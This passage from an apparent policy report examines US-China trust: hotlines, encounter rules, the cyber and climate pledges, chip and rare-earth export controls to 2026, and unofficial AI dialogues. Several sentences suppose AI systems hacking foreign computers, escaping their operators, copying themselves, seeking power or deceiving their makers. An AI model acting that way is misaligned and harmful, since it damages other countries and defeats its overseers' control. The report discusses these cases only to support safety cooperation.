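The procedure makes the link unsuitable for emergencies. A caller must give 48 hours' notice, according to Elmgren and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The two sides schedule a call only after one has asked for it and the other has agreed. An AI system that had started breaking into foreign computers could do most of its damage before the call took place. The person at the Chinese end may also lack the authority to decide anything. In 2024 the Chinese defence minister did not sit on the Central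 Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines*.

China can run faster hotlines when it wants to. At least six along its disputed border with India let battalion and brigade commanders speak to each other immediately. Soldiers have died in fights on that border, so both armies have a reason to answer.

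### Rules for encounters at sea and in the air

In 2014 the United States and China joined other Pacific states in adopting the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a voluntary set of rules for warships that meet by chance. They then signed two bilateral memoranda, one on notifying each other of major military activities and the other on safe behaviour when their ships or aircraft meet. In 2015 they added detailed rules for encounters in the air.

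The record in the air is poor. The U.S. Air Force's *U.S. Focuses on Deterrence as China Raises Stakes in Indo-Pacific* cites a Pentagon count of more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous ten years. Chinese pilots flew too close or too fast, or released flares. In another U.S. Air Force report, Ely Ratner, the Pentagon official responsible for the region, put the total at nearly 300 including intercepts of American allies' aircraft.

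These American figures don't include the number of flights, so they don't show whether each flight became more dangerous, and they can't show how pilots would have behaved without the rules. But Ratner called the intercepts a coordinated campaign. If he is right, the Chinese pilots did not need clearer rules, because their commanders wanted American crews to feel unsafe. Beijing objects to the American flights themselves, which the 2014 and 2015 rules do not restrict.

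The rules also cover less than they seem to. Stokes and Cooper point out that China has resisted extending such arrangements to coast guards or to its maritime militia, fishing boats that support the state's claims at sea. Both take part in many of the confrontations in the South China Sea. Still, neither government has renounced the rules. The two militaries met for maritime talks in November 2024 and reviewed how well they were following the code, according to Nghiên cứu Biển Đông, a Vietnamese research site.

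### The promise not to steal commercial secrets

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property, such as a company's designs, to give companies at home an economic advantage, or knowingly help others to do so. The promise did not cover ordinary spying, so each government could still hack the other's army.

For a time the promise seemed to work. The American security company FireEye examined 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that it believed were based in China or worked in Chinese interests. Of these, 182 were on American organisations' networks. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) charts the number of break-ins active each month, which Lawfare reads as falling from between 60 and 70 in 2014 to fewer than ten from autumn 2015. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*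 (2016) quoted security executives and government advisers who thought China was keeping its word.

But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye thinks it had several causes. Xi was bringing military hackers under central control, and his anti-corruption campaign punished officials who used state resources for private gain. Security firms had published detailed accounts of Chinese hacking units. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial espionage. John Carlin, who had overseen such cases at the Justice Department, pointed to those charges when MIT Technology Review reported on the decline. Washington was also preparing sanctions in the weeks before the 2015 summit.

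Fortune (2016) raised the possibility that the hackers had instead become better at hiding. FireEye could count only the break-ins it found, mostly among its own customers. It was also hard to tell what the stolen data was for. Thirteen groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the promise, and some were after navigation technology, which could interest both manufacturers and air forces.

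The promise cannot have started the decline, though it may have helped to prolong it. Washington obtained it by threatening sanctions, so it was weaker evidence of good intentions than an unforced concession. The promise didn't last. According to Stokes and Cooper, the hotline and other cybersecurity cooperation that the two governments had announced collapsed. In November 2018, during the trade war, Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the promise. Private companies could observe break-ins without either government's permission, an advantage over most arms control, but they could not observe what the hackers' employers intended.

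### August 2022 and February 2023

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which Beijing regards as part of China. The Washington Times (2024) reported that China responded by cancelling or suspending several exchanges with the United States, including the maritime safety talks. China never formally suspended the telephone link, but Elmgren and Koh think the other cancellations made it unusable.

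On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States for several days. Washington said it was for spying, and Beijing said it was a civilian balloon that had blown off course. The American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused the request (CNN, 2023). China's defence ministry said the United States had "failed to create a proper atmosphere" for a conversation, according to The Hindu. The United States had also reduced contact when its secretary of state, Antony Blinken, called off a trip to China over the balloon.

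The refusal probably did little direct harm, because the balloon was already down and no further clash was imminent. But the silence lasted much longer than the incident. AFP's *China declines meeting with US defense chief* (2023) reports that in May China turned down a meeting in Singapore between Austin and the new Chinese defence minister, Li Shangfu. Li had been under American sanctions since 2018. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2023) says that the Chinese military mostly refused, cancelled or ignored American requests for contact throughout 2022 and into 2023.

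Joe Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to resume military contacts, including the maritime talks, according to Breaking Defense. The maritime working group met in Honolulu the following April (Clark, 2024, *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*). Much of the surge in risky intercepts came while the talks were suspended. This doesn't prove that the suspension caused the surge, because the Pentagon dates its start to autumn 2021, before Pelosi's visit.

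### A safety device or a licence for risk

American officials generally treat a hotline as a safety device, because a quick conversation can stop an accident from becoming a war. Many Chinese analysts think a reliable hotline would make accidents more likely, because American commanders may send reconnaissance planes closer to the Chinese coast if they know that a call can settle a collision. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, writes that China deliberately refuses and delays calls to show resolve. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, argued in 2021 that a hotline was useless without political or military trust, and blamed the United States for the lack of it.

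Stokes and Cooper accept the logic but apply it to China. They worry that Chinese leaders who feel sure an incident will not escalate may take more risks against American forces, short of open fighting. They think Beijing wants crisis arrangements mainly for direct clashes with the US military, where it might lose control, and avoids them with weaker neighbours it can pressure. But China does have naval or coast guard hotlines with Vietnam and the Philippines, though it has repeatedly left Philippine calls unanswered. Pacific Forum (2022) goes further and claims that China sees hotlines as tools for manipulating crises. It concludes that adding more would only give Washington false hope.

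Some of the silence may come from bureaucracy rather than policy. Victor Cha, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told The Christian Science Monitor that no Chinese officer wants to carry bad news to the top. Evan Medeiros, a former White House official, blames collective decision-making. If they are right, quicker procedures and officials with authority to speak could help, though a better phone line would not end silence that is deliberate policy.

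An American president waiting for a reply from China cannot tell why it hasn't answered. China's leaders may see no immediate danger of escalation, as the Jamestown Foundation suggests, or officials may be afraid to wake their superiors. It would therefore be risky to assume the first explanation is correct.

The Chinese objection applies less to an AI incident channel, because a warning that a model has escaped its operators does not help anyone fly closer to another country's coast. The channel might still make a government slightly more willing to test dangerous systems, if that government thought it could explain an accident afterwards.

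### The climate pledges of 2014

In November 2014 Obama and Xi announced climate targets together in Beijing. The United States intended to cut its greenhouse gas emissions by 26 to 28% from their 2005 level by 2025. China intended its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and about 20% of its energy to come from non-fossil sources by then. The targets were not legally binding, and neither country promised to take any action in the other's territory. The announcement made it easier for almost 200 governments to reach the Paris Agreement a year later, because the two largest emitters had already said what they would do.

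These were parallel national pledges. Each government would carry out its own pledge by changing power stations, factories and cars at home, and would get some of the benefit, such as cleaner air or new industries, even if the other didn't keep its pledge. In McManus et al.'s terms, each side's payoff was fairly independent of its rival's choice, so the pledges needed less trust than an agreement to cut missiles.

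Parallel pledges also continued through bad relations. The United States left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026, but China did not abandon its targets in response. By 2024 China was already getting close to 20% of its energy from non-fossil sources. American emissions were about a fifth below their 2005 level, well short of the target for 2025. The comparison makes such pledges look somewhat better than they are, because both governments chose targets they had domestic reasons to pursue. Parallel pledges could suit safety tests for AI models, which protect a country's own people whatever its rival does. They would suit limits on training less well, since a country that kept its limit while its rival did not could fall behind.

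### What kept a channel open

Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue on AI that borrows from the maritime agreement. The paper concludes that Washington and Beijing can sustain such dialogues when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part.

Regular meetings did not prevent suspensions, but they seem to have made it easier to resume contact afterwards. When Biden and Xi decided to restore contacts, the maritime talks already had a format and a list of unfinished business, and officers met within five months. A newer dialogue between the two countries' joint staffs had no such routine. The generals agreed to it in 2017 and met once before China cancelled the 2018 session in protest at American sanctions. Like the maritime talks, the telephone link had a narrow purpose, but the two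 militaries used it too rarely for answering calls to become routine.

The laboratory exchanges do not fit the finding well. They had regular workshops, a limited subject and scientists on both sides who valued them, yet contact between the weapons laboratories never returned to its old form. The participants' enthusiasm did little to protect the programme once American politicians had described it as a gift to Chinese spies. It is also hard to use "both sides see value" to predict whether a channel will last, because outsiders usually judge whether a government values a channel by whether it keeps the channel open.

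Limiting talks to a narrow subject cannot keep other disputes out, either. The former American diplomat Jay Kimmel recalls that past dialogues turned into exchanges of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. Beijing cancelled maritime safety talks over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, for example, although the visit had nothing to do with safety at sea. Elmgren and Koh therefore recommend that civilian agencies run any AI channel, since disputes are especially likely to disrupt military contacts. Civilian nuclear work survived after 1999, which supports their recommendation, but Beijing also suspended its climate talks with Washington in August 2022.

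## 2018 to 2026: export controls, rare earths and de-risking

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. It said ZTE had lied about complying with a settlement over illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE depended on American chips, and within weeks it had stopped most of its operations. Trump intervened on ZTE's behalf after speaking to Xi, and in July the department lifted the ban in return for a $1 billion fine and other conditions. Beijing had reason to conclude that the United States could shut down a large Chinese company by withholding chips, and that an American president might trade away a legal case.

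### From named companies to a whole country

The United States already distrusted ZTE and its larger rival Huawei. A House committee had warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts in a report on Chinese AI. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. A year later it extended the restriction to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American tools, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. Trump also linked Huawei to the trade talks. When Canada arrested the company's finance chief at Washington's request in December 2018, he said he would intervene in the case if that helped him get a trade deal.

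On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of a whole category of chips to all of China. Exporters needed a licence for any chip that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second and had a performance score of at least 4,800. The score, now called total processing performance (TPP), is how many trillion operations a chip can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. The rule also covered the machines China would need to make such chips itself.

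Nvidia responded with a version for China that computed just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this loophole by no longer testing connection speed. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 on the rule's performance measure but has plenty of fast memory, which helps more with running models than with training them. In January 2025, days before Joe Biden left office, the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), or AI Diffusion Rule, extended licensing to most of the world and to the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of some advanced models.

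The Trump administration dropped that plan in May 2025. It had begun to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in April, but reversed course in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying the chips, which they said might contain hidden controls. In December, after meeting Xi in South Korea, Trump said Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers and pay 25% of the proceeds to the United States, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

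The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. It allowed case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the 2022 threshold.

### Rare earths and the truce of 2025

China's main countermeasure was an export licence system of its own. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and optics. It banned their sale to the United States in December 2024, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, China required licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, which magnets need to work at high temperatures. Within weeks, carmakers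 in America and Europe were short of magnets.

Talks in Geneva and London lowered the tariffs and restarted magnet shipments, but the relief lasted only until the autumn. On 29 September 2025 the United States extended the Entity List to any company at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October China announced its broadest controls yet, which added five rare earths and, for the first time, covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) points out that the United States had long used this method for semiconductors. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff.

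Trump and Xi agreed to de-escalate when they met on 30 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the ownership rule until 9 November 2026, and China suspended its October controls for a year. China kept the licensing requirements it introduced in April 2025, so exporters still need permission for each shipment of dysprosium and terbium.

On 9 November 2026, a day before its pause on new rare earth controls was due to expire, China extended the pause by only two months, to 10 January 2027. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) describes this as part of a wider suspension of tariffs and countermeasures while the two governments negotiate a lasting trade deal. Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026) reports that later that month Beijing also extended a separate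 pause on critical mineral restrictions, to 27 January. Short extensions keep the pressure on Washington, and the rare earth extension expires a few weeks after the two presidents are due to meet in Miami.

In late 2025 each government gave up a measure it had only just introduced and could bring back with an announcement. These steps resemble the exchange of concessions that Osgood recommended, but a state that meant to exploit the other would have made the same concession to gain time. Neither side therefore learned much about the other's intentions from the truce, though it confirmed that each could hurt the other quickly.

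### Rented computing power

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent one in a foreign data centre and use it over the internet. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. That requirement does not cover chips that, say, a Malaysian company owns and rents to a Chinese one.

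A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers that case. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, suppliers need a licence for advanced chips if they know a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. That is the computing power of about 760 H200s, whereas the largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips. Operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the work between sites, because linked data centres count as one. Operators already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

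Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the US government thinks middlemen there are likely to pass them on to China. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, and systems that recommend products or posts are also exempt (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions.

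The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop companies from using rented chips to get around limits on physical shipments. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, not the bureau. It took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

### How many chips reach China

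By July 2026 Washington had licensed more buyers of the H200, but legal deliveries were still negligible, as Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*. Much of the delay came from the Chinese side. The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reported that Beijing would now let companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance buy a limited number, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, if each explained how many it wanted and why. Analysts quoted by Feng (2026) in *Game-changer?* thought Beijing wanted to ease a shortage of training chips while still pursuing self-sufficiency.

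The first H200 deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. Each company apparently had American licences for up to 100,000 chips, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed H200-family chips to China in its third quarter and stopped shipping them, according to *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (Bloomberg, 2026).

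AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that on 20 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's efforts to build its own chips. That is an odd description of a quarter worth $2.4 billion, though it fits what came after. Because Beijing decides who may buy, orders reflect what officials allow, which may be much less than Chinese companies want. Some companies go to a lot of trouble to get Nvidia's chips by other routes.

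Trade records contain one sign of chip smuggling to China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of matching exports. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips, because smugglers have to hide shipments from the exporting country but have less reason to hide them from Chinese customs. It isn't proof, because two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port.

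*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American officials suspect that it also passed chips into China. *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026) reported in November 2026 that chips had also reached universities on American blacklists.

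Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling. On 3 December he conceded to a Senate committee that smugglers had probably diverted some of Nvidia's chips, according to the Associated Press' *Jensen Huang concedes that computers with Nvidia's chips have been improperly diverted* (2026).

For an agreement on AI training, chip smuggling is a bigger problem than chip rental. An inspector can find a rented chip in a known data centre and ask its owner who uses it, but there may be no record of a smuggled chip.

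### Chinese models in American products

Americans are also worried about technology coming from China to the United States. Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them. The chairmen of two House committees published a report on this on 20 November 2026. It names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor, as companies that used such models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

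The House Homeland Security Committee found that companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States has no open alternative at the same price and quality. It also says that much of China's progress comes from extracting the abilities of American models, and that Beijing supports open release to make other countries dependent. The chairmen compare this with Huawei and expect that removing the models later would take years and cost billions of dollars.

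The comparison is only partly convincing. A telephone network needs spare parts and updates from its supplier, while a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever Beijing decides. Chinese models therefore give China a much weaker chokepoint than magnets do. The report's other concern, that a model may behave in ways ordinary tests don't reveal, is harder to dismiss. But it applies to American models too, and shared testing might address it better than a ban.

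Washington had already ordered civilian federal agencies in October to stop using Chinese AI. China's commerce ministry objected, saying that China gives equal weight to development and security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026).

### What the controls do to trust

The Chinese government sees the chip controls as an attempt to hold China back. After the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesman said that the United States had stretched the idea of national security too far and was suppressing China's high-tech industries. He called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's own controls of October 2025 covered goods made in other countries, which weakens the complaint about long-arm jurisdiction.

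American documents give the Chinese reading some support. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed the H200 rule, it still cited the need to maintain American "technological superiority". An American official may think of that as protection against a more dangerous Chinese army, but a Chinese official cannot tell whether it also means keeping China poorer. The security dilemma recurs when China builds its own chips as insurance and Washington takes this as a sign that China is preparing for a conflict.

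Chip rules also tie AI safety to the trade dispute. China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) said on 17 November that the new rule departed from the "important consensus" of the two presidents. It asked Washington to return to consultation and promised countermeasures otherwise. On that view, chip licences and commitments on AI are part of the same bargain.

The American side also mixes trade and AI safety. Bessent's department wrote the chip rule, and he also spoke for the administration on the trade talks and on the presidents' commitment to keep humans in charge of military AI. He said competition would not affect the commitment. But the tariff truce is still unsettled, and Beijing could suspend AI talks over chips, as it suspended talks on safety at sea in 2022 over a visit to Taiwan. Linking the issues can occasionally help, because a government that wants little from safety talks may join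 them in the hope of getting chips.

Frequent changes of policy do a different kind of damage.

| Measure | Announced | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| American ban on supplying ZTE | April 2018 | Lifted in July 2018 |
| Chinese ban on selling gallium and germanium to the United States | December 2024 | Paused in November 2025, now until 27 January 2027 |
| American AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Abandoned in May 2025, mostly repealed in November 2026 |
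| American licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | Licences promised in July 2025 |
| American rule on companies owned by listed ones | September 2025 | Suspended for a year in November 2025 |
| Chinese controls on five more rare earths | October 2025 | Paused in November 2025, now until 10 January 2027 |

All six measures changed within a year. A government that relaxes its controls so easily may be open to a deal, but its partner also has to expect that government to change its mind about the deal. If Washington offered Beijing steady access to H200s in return for limits on training, Chinese planners would have to ask whether the offer would survive the next election or the next scandal at Nvidia.

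Controls also make the two countries less dependent on each other, and dependence can lead even an exploitative state to cooperate. In the payoffs used earlier for Kydd's model, such a state gets 2 by cheating a cooperating partner and 1 if both cooperate. Suppose the partner can retaliate by cutting off supplies, which lowers the cheater's payoff by 1.2. Cheating then yields only 0.8, so the state cooperates. Once it has found other suppliers, a cut-off might lower its payoff by only 0.5. Cheating would then yield 1.5, so its partner could no longer rely on it, even though its motives have not changed.

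This is already happening in ordinary trade. China's share of American goods imports fell from about 22% in 2017 to about 13% in 2024, though some Chinese goods now arrive through Vietnam or Mexico. It will take longer for the most sensitive goods, such as refined rare earths.

American and Chinese scientists have also lost contact. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that prosecuted several academics for hiding Chinese ties. Many of those cases collapsed. The two governments renewed their 1979 science agreement in December 2024, but only for basic research, which leaves out most work on AI. The number of Chinese students at American universities fell by more than a quarter between the academic years 2019–20 and 2024–25, though the pandemic explains part of that fall. This loss of contact matters because the Soviet–American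 seismic stations and the Argentine–Brazilian inspections both depended on experts who already knew each other and had a plan ready.

### The case for controls

Someone who accepts all of this can still think the controls are worthwhile. If advanced AI can help with cyberattacks or weapons, a government that doesn't trust its rival is safer if the rival gets it later. The controls seem to have delayed China somewhat. China has far less AI compute than the United States, and Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. The Cold War embargo on technology also did not prevent arms control.

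A lead may make it easier for Washington to sign an agreement. In the single-round version of Kydd's model, let L be what a state loses if it cooperates and its partner cheats. A security-seeking state cooperates if its trust is at least L/(1 + L). When L is 1, the state needs trust of 0.5. If a large lead means the United States could survive some Chinese cheating, L might fall to 0.25, and trust of 0.2 would be enough.

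Controls also give governments something to trade. Beijing suspended its October 2025 measures only when Washington suspended the ownership rule. The licences and monthly reports that controls require may also make chips easier to count, because they record who has how many. An agreement that limited training would need such records as a starting point, and checks on the chips themselves could build on them.

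A weakness in the argument about the lead is that the same lead raises the trust Beijing needs. If it means that China could never catch up after being cheated, China's L might be 20, and it would need trust of about 0.95. Controls that lower the trust Washington needs may raise the trust Beijing needs by more. This matters a lot for an agreement that freezes both countries where they are, and less for one that mostly limits the leading country.

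The United States has also used the leverage from export controls for purposes other than AI safety. In the announced terms for H200 sales, Washington asked for a quarter of the proceeds but no commitment on AI safety. Chip bans also make chips harder to count, because they encourage smuggling and protect Huawei from competition, and outsiders can see less of smuggled chips and Huawei's sales than of licensed sales to a known customer. Controls on chipmaking machines are less of a problem for counting, because the machines are few and large, one Dutch company makes the most advanced kind, and fewer advanced factories would mean fewer places to inspect.

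### De-risking in Europe

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, popularized the term "de-risking" in March 2023, when she said that Europe should de-risk its relations with China rather than decouple from it. The G7 adopted the idea that May. In November 2026 Bessent said that the United States did not want to decouple either: "We just need to de-risk." But European governments mostly want to depend less on Chinese materials and keep selling to China, while Washington also wants China to have less computing power.

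Export controls have caused friction between the United States and its allies. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines to China, and from 2023, under American pressure, it restricted some older ones too. ASML lost sales because of a policy made largely in Washington. The AI Diffusion Rule then limited how many chips 17 of the 27 EU members could buy. According to Morrison Foerster, the Trump administration abandoned the rule amid protests from allies and industry.

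The dispute over Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, shows how quickly a European government can get caught between the United States and China. On 30 September 2025, a day after the American ownership rule put Nexperia at risk of Entity List restrictions, the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at the company, saying it feared the loss of technology. China responded by stopping exports from Nexperia's plant in China, which packages most of its chips, and European carmakers warned that they might have to halt production. The Dutch suspended their order in November. An AI agreement that relied on limiting chip supply would need the Netherlands, and Dutch ministers now know that China can retaliate by cutting off chips that European industry needs.

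### What professionals and publics think

American politics mostly pushes towards tighter controls. When Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, senators of both parties criticised the company for endangering national security. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, also asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

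The experts who advise American politicians on China disagree more than they seem to. For *Under Pressure*, Cerny and Truex (2024) surveyed 495 people from American think tanks and research organisations in 2023 and interviewed 55 members of the foreign-policy community. They found a wide range of views on China within both parties. But 22% of respondents said they or their colleagues had felt social pressure to express certain views on China, usually more confrontational ones. Many feared others would think them naive, or compromised by their ties to the country. Some said they presented their proposals as responses to threats to make them more persuasive, and one interviewee called the result "hawkflation".

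In an experiment within the survey, half of the respondents had to give their names at the start, and the others stayed anonymous. Cerny and Truex had predicted that people would sound more hawkish under their own names, but overall they did not. Only those who reported pressure did, and the researchers looked at that group after the original prediction had failed, so the result is suggestive at best. The sample is also limited, since only 6.3% of those invited completed the survey and 73% of those who did leaned Democratic. Even so, if some American experts sound more hostile than they are, Chinese officials who read their articles will underestimate how many Americans would support an agreement.

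The Chinese public is hostile too, but its views can change quickly. *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, by Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues, reports a telephone survey of 1,002 adults in mainland China between April and June 2025. Only 17% called the United States a friend of China, and 55% saw economic competition with it as a major threat. But 71% thought that trade with the United States strengthened China's security, and 61% wanted Beijing to cooperate with the United States while also limiting American power.

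On 12 May, during the interviews, the two governments announced the tariff deal they had reached in Geneva. The share of respondents who saw the United States as a friend rose from 13% before the announcement to 20% after it, and support for a policy of friendly cooperation rose from 18% to 28%. The margin of error is about four points for the whole sample and wider for the before and after groups, and people who answered later may have differed from those who answered early. People in China may also be careful about what they tell a stranger on the telephone. Still, several answers moved in the same direction after a deal that only undid part of a tariff increase from the month before.

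## 2019 to April 2026: first talks on AI between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese experts had been discussing military AI for four years before their governments agreed to. In July 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, proposed a dialogue on AI and national security to Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. She chaired the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The first round took place that October, and the two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

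### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue works

None of the participants speaks for a government, though several used to. Colin Kahl, who was leading the American team by 2025, had run policy at the Pentagon under Biden. His team included specialists in AI, cybersecurity and war games, and the Chinese team draws on a pool of more than 20 experts. The teams meet in neutral countries and published nothing for the first few years, as participants recalled in Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025). R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part, argues in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that serving officials have no time for a hundred hours of discussion, and that governments can disown whatever the experts come up with.

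The teams began by exchanging memos on how AI systems fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, thinks the memos had the most effect. If American officers believe their Chinese counterparts don't understand the dangers, they will expect China to deploy unsafe weapons early, and they may cut corners to keep up. A Chinese memo that describes the dangers correctly weakens that reason for cutting corners, although it can't show that the Chinese army will act on what the memo says.

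The teams then played war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote scenarios in which players could not tell whether China or the United States had caused an accident. When the teams met in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same side. The two teams took turns proposing scenarios, and each learned something from the concerns the other chose to raise.

A separate series of unofficial talks, whose participants include the retired American general Jack Shanahan, used a similar exercise. In it, an autonomous weapon kills a pilot from another country because of a software fault, and the weapon's owner says it was an accident. Participants concluded that no rival would believe this unless the owner could point to serious safety testing beforehand. They therefore moved from general principles to standards for testing weapons and investigating accidents (DefenseScoop, *Experts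 link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024). An incident channel would have the same problem, because a government could send a warning quickly and still be unable to prove it was true.

Language has also caused problems. Shanahan found that Chinese participants might say "platform" where Americans said "system", and that the two sides meant different things by an autonomous weapon. They misunderstood each other until both wrote down their definitions. Brookings and Tsinghua do this systematically. They choose terms together, each team compiles its own definitions, from government documents where possible, and they compare the results without trying to merge them. They discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024 and published their first glossaries that August. A year after the first Munich session, they proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine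 of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) defines a catastrophic risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. An AI-run cyberattack that cut off a third of America's power stations would not meet that definition. If the two governments promised to report "catastrophic" incidents to each other but only China's definition included such an attack, Beijing would expect to be told about it, while Washington would see no duty to report it.

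Results reach officials informally. Shanahan's group discussed its plans with Pentagon officials before a meeting in Thailand in May 2024 and arranged to report back afterwards. One former official told DefenseScoop that he and his colleagues tell old workmates about the talks over a beer, and "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side". The Americans evidently can't be sure who in Beijing hears about the talks.

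### What the scientists asked for

In October 2023, leading AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started a more public series of talks, the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The group has met five times, in or near Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. Its first statement called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance (CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*).

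In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines against developing AI that can copy or improve itself autonomously, seek power, deceive its makers, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Their statement from Venice that September, which Gardels reproduces in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, described how governments might enforce these limits. Developers would have to show their own country's authorities that a model would not cross the red lines, with stricter checks as its abilities approached them. An international body would bring national safety authorities together and ensure that states required developers to register their models. Countries that ignored its standards might lose access to markets. The scientists also wanted funds for safety and verification research, which would eventually equal a third of spending on AI research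 and development.

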